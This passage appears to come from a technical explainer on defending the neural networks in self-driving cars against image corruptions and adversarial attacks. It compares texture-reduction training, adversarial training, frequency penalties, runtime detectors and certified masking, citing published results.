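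Smoothing the training images removes texture more thoroughly but lowers accuracy more. After Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues trained a CNN on mildly smoothed Cityscapes images, it scored 57.9% on ordinary ones, about 15 points below a CNN with ordinary training. They attacked both networks with the fast gradient sign method at four strengths, once to cause any error and once to push each pixel towards its least likely class. The texture-insensitive network kept a larger share of its normal accuracy in five of the eight settings, and the researchers do not claim a general improvement. Even in those five, it may have labelled fewer pixels correctly, because its normal accuracy was lower. The attack is also weak, as it takes only a single step.

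Training on the earlier mixture, in which a fifth of the images were smoothed, lowered performance by only about two points, but the attack tests did not include a network trained this way.

Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, penalise texture inside the network. During training, they leave each image as it is or apply blur, speckle noise or a colour change. A side branch tries to tell from the network's features which of the four it was. The branch learns to guess well, but the rest of the network receives the opposite correction:

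$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{texture}}}{\partial \theta}$$

Here α is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty, and $L_{\text{texture}}$ is the branch's error. Because of the plus sign, the update increases that error, so the network gradually loses the features that reveal how the surface was altered.

With this penalty and a final stage that compares image parts with learned examples, a ResNet-50 classified 29.7% of cue-conflict images by texture, down from 55.1%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.9 points. But the share of shape answers rose less, from 19.1% to 29.8%, while answers that matched neither cue grew from about 26% to 40%. Much of the change is therefore lost texture recognition, not better use of shape.

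The network also had higher shape accuracy than the ordinary one on cue-conflict images with heavy speckle noise, at 48.1% against 34.9%. Its training included speckle noise, though, so this result is only weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar noise. The experiments used ten everyday categories and did not test weather, deliberate attacks or driving scenes.

### Is shape the reason?

Stylised training makes texture useless as a clue, and it also shows the network a much wider variety of images. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated these two effects by training some networks on edge maps, which are black and white drawings of an image's edges. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding variety of style.

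The study trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, and all reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows how each network classified 100 cue-conflict images and how accurate it was on average across 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur and weather.

| Images used besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
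|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made a network classify cue-conflict images by shape much more often than training on stylised photographs did, but it did not improve performance on corrupted images. Of the four networks trained with extra images, the one that performed best on corrupted images classified by shape least often. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety of style causes the improvement on corrupted images and that the preference for shape is a by-product. Cue-conflict images are a disputed measure, but a test with shuffled image pieces also indicated that edge maps increased the use of shape more than stylised photographs did.

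In another experiment, researchers kept an ordinary network's filters fixed and used blurred images to retrain only the settings that rescale each layer's output. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network evidently already had features that survive blur but gave them little weight. This isn't a practical defence, because it requires knowing the corruption in advance.

The coloured street scenes fit the same explanation. Kamann and colleagues credit shape for their gains, but when they used the flat coloured maps without blending in any of the photograph, the network learned to segment them and became no more robust. It improved only when the training images combined strange colours with some real texture, and the best result in the table above also came from a blend. (Two researchers, Robin Hutmacher and Jan Hendrik Metzen, worked on both studies.)

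*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Neither a preference for shape nor a preference for certain frequencies was enough to predict how well a network handled unfamiliar images overall. This is only a correlation, but together with the edge-map experiment it makes it hard to defend a general rule that a stronger preference for shape makes a network more robust. Neither study rules out that shape helps in particular cases, such as a car repainted in an unfamiliar pattern.

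### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training addresses deliberate attacks directly, by attacking the network throughout its training. Its objective has two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the change δ, within the budget ε, that most increases the error $J$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer minimization adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that worst-case error. Researchers can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with PGD. For each batch of labelled images, they typically run seven PGD steps of a size such as 2/255, then update the network to label the altered images correctly.

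The linear classifier from earlier shows what this does. If input value $i$ points towards the correct label by $\mu_i$ on average, and its weight $w_i$ has the right sign, it adds $|w_i|\mu_i$ to the average evidence for the correct answer. An attacker can take away $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which leaves

$$|w_i|\,(\mu_i - \varepsilon)$$

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, an edge with an average signal of 40/255 is still useful. But a faint surface pattern with a signal of 3/255 does more harm than good, so training drives its weight towards zero. The network then loses the help that the pattern gave on ordinary images.

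Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) give a typical result in *Absum*, where they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven-step attacks at 8/255 and tested it with 100-step attacks at several budgets.

| Budget in the test | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 48.8% | 29.2% | 14.5% | 6.1% |

An ordinary network's accuracy falls below 1% at 8/255, so the improvement is real, and later networks do better. But protection fades quickly once perturbations exceed the budget used in training, and at 20/255 the improved network did worse than guessing.

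These figures come from small photographs with one label each. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study segmentation in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*. They argue that existing attacks make poor training material because they ignore how neighbouring regions depend on each other. Their attack starts with the pixels where the network is least confident and spreads to those where it is more confident. They report that it does more damage than existing attacks and that training on it makes networks more robust.

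*IPG* (2025) trains object detectors on images with adversarial patches, which are closer to what someone could stick on a sign than faint noise over the whole frame is. Half the training images were clean, to protect ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on clean images still fell somewhat, although the paper describes it as maintained.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training with seven attack steps per update needs about eight rounds of forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, so a training run that would otherwise take one day takes more than a week.

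Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, by an amount that depends on the task. In tests by Krishnamachari and colleagues, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 81.8% on 25 ImageNet classes, from 94.9% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.2% to 58.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

The failures on other kinds of change are more worrying for a car. On the 25 ImageNet classes, the adversarially trained network scored 13.7% in simulated fog, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary one, and 18.5% instead of 40.9% on low-contrast images. It did slightly better in snow and on compressed images. Yin and colleagues had found a smaller loss in fog on CIFAR-10. Fog is a large, smooth change, unlike the small ones in the training attacks. A sticker also falls outside the training budget because it changes a few pixels by a lot.

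Adversarial training seems to make networks use coarser evidence, which is only partly the same as using shape. Krishnamachari and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 photographs into four squares and shuffled them. The ordinary network kept 70% of its normal accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 55%, so the adversarially trained network depended more on the overall arrangement. With nine squares, the gap narrowed to 48% against 43%. The adversarially trained networks were also most sensitive to low frequencies, but these contain broad patches of brightness and colour as well as outlines. Kim and colleagues found no significant shift towards shape in 12 adversarially trained networks.

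### Changing the frequencies a network uses

A cheaper approach is to penalise sensitivity to chosen frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues split the network's gradient into waves and calculate the share of its power, $P_k$, at each frequency $k$. To discourage the use of fine detail in an image $N$ pixels wide, they minimise

$$J + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a 224-pixel image, this penalises sensitivity to waves that repeat more often than about every six pixels. Another version rewards the network for spreading its sensitivity evenly over the frequencies. Both need an extra backward pass in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 25 ImageNet classes.

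| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Fine detail penalised | 83.8 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Sensitivity spread evenly | 88.5 | 65.8 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 53.0 |

Penalising fine detail helped most with blur, which destroys fine detail anyway. Spreading the sensitivity helped more in bad weather and improved accuracy on clean images, although on CIFAR-10 it lowered that accuracy by seven points. Neither method removes the weakness to deliberate attacks, which shift to the frequencies the network still uses.

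Kanai and colleagues focus on the single-wave attack of Tsuzuku and Sato. The direct remedy is to cap how strongly each layer can amplify any wave. On CIFAR-10, this cap raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under the most damaging wave from 11.4% to 74.0% but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.7% to 88.4%. Calculating the cap is slow, and becomes much slower with larger images.

Absum, the paper's own method, takes about a tenth of the time. It penalises the absolute value of the sum of each filter's numbers, and reached 53.9% accuracy under the worst wave and 89.7% on clean images. It is not entirely clear why it works. The sum of a filter is its response to uniform brightness, so a filter like (−1, 2, −1), which sums to zero, incurs no penalty even though it responds strongly to fine stripes. Absum alone did not help against PGD, and combined with adversarial training it added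 less than one percentage point of accuracy at 8/255.

Cleaner downsampling, covered earlier, caused little or no loss of accuracy on everyday photographs. But it discards fine detail that a driving network may need to read a distant sign, so the loss may be larger in driving.

### Detecting an attack on the road

Engineers could also leave the driving network unchanged and add a detector that flags images that look tampered with. Patch detectors look for a suspicious region and blank it out. Sahu and colleagues built AD², which checks whole frames by comparing overlapping views from three cameras and images from two successive moments. It classifies each set of images as normal, blurred by sound waves that shake the camera's stabiliser, striped by electromagnetic interference, or altered with the faint ghost-object pattern described earlier.

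In the CARLA simulator, the detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. But it had been trained on all three attacks. Two methods that flag unusual images without training on attacks detected none of the ghost-object frames.

The test also doesn't show that false alarms are rare enough for driving. It produced none in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be about one in 600. At 20 frames a second, that would be roughly 120 false alarms an hour, far too many for a car that stops whenever the alarm goes off.

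Printed and painted patterns are harder to detect by checking for consistency across cameras and frames. A sticker on a sign is physically there, so it appears in the views of overlapping cameras and stays in place from one frame to the next, which leaves few inconsistencies to detect.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Someone who knows that a car has a detector will not use a pattern that sets it off. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $J$ the driving network's error, the attacker can search for a change that maximises

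$$J(x+\delta) - \lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

and raise λ until the alarm stays silent. The resulting pattern may do less damage than the original, but a defence that has faced only the original attack gives no idea how much less. This is called adaptive evaluation. It matters for filters too. A filter can make PGD fail simply by giving it useless gradients, and an attacker can get round that by replacing the filter with a smooth approximation while computing the attack.

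AD² has not been tested against attackers who know about it. Sahu and colleagues assume attackers lack that knowledge, and argue that shaping sound or electromagnetic waves precisely enough to evade the detector would be difficult. That is plausible for those two attacks, but it doesn't apply to the ghost-object pattern, which an attacker computes as exact pixel values and could optimise against a copy of the detector. Sahu and colleagues also cite earlier research that bypassed ten detection methods, so AD²'s perfect score does not show that it would stop an informed attacker.

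### A guarantee against small patches

Certified masking avoids this problem because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Suppose a patch is at most 32 pixels wide, which is 2% of the area of a 224-pixel image. If square masks 64 pixels wide are placed at 33-pixel intervals, 36 of them are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. When that mask is applied, the network receives nothing the attacker controls.

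The car can't identify that mask in advance, so it runs the network once with each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it accepts the result. If some differ from the majority, it takes each mask that produced a differing prediction and reruns the network with every other mask added in turn. It accepts a minority prediction only if that prediction stays the same in all of these reruns, and otherwise keeps the majority prediction.

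This procedure always gives the right label if the network would label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If a minority answer is wrong, the procedure rejects it because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the right label. If the majority is wrong, the first mask that covers the patch gives the right answer, and no second mask can change it. Engineers can check this condition on labelled test images and report the share that pass as certified accuracy. On the road, the correct label is unknown, so the car cannot confirm that the guarantee applies to the sign in front of it.

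The delay could be serious. If one run takes 5 milliseconds and the car's computer can't run several at once, 36 runs take 180 milliseconds, while a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Each answer that differs from the majority then requires up to 35 more runs.

Object size is the other limit. A stop sign 50 metres away was only 30 pixels wide in the earlier camera example, so a single mask can hide it completely and prevent the network from identifying it. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small, distant objects, unless the software first crops and enlarges them, which requires a detector that an attacker could also target. A mask large enough to cover camouflage over a whole vehicle, or dirt along 36 metres of road, would hide too much of the scene.

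### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it addresses | Evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-coloured training images | Reliance on surface pattern | Kamann and colleagues: large gains on noise, some in fog | Little accuracy, 2.5% more training time | Worse with compression, no attack results |
| Smoothed training images | Reliance on surface pattern | Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues: better in 5 of 8 attack settings | About 15 points of mean IoU | Only a single-step attack tested |
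| Texture penalty | Features that reveal surface changes | Anilkumar Girija and colleagues: texture answers fell from 55% to 30% | 0.9 points of accuracy | Ten classes, no weather, attacks or driving |
| Adversarial training | Sensitivity to many small changes | Kanai and colleagues: 49% accuracy at 8/255 | 3–17 points of accuracy, about eight times the computing | Fog, larger changes, patches |
| Frequency penalties | Sensitivity to chosen waves | Krishnamachari and colleagues: gains in blur and weather | From a 4-point gain to a 14-point loss | Attackers use other frequencies |
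| Cleaner downsampling | Aliasing | Grabinski and Keuper: more resistance to attacks | Some fine detail | Effect of aliasing alone unknown |
| Runtime detection | Altered camera frames | Sahu and colleagues: no errors on three known attacks | 0.16 milliseconds per check | New attacks, informed attackers, painted objects |
| Certified masking | Small patches | Mathematical proof for images that pass the check | Dozens of network runs per frame | Distant objects, large painted surfaces |
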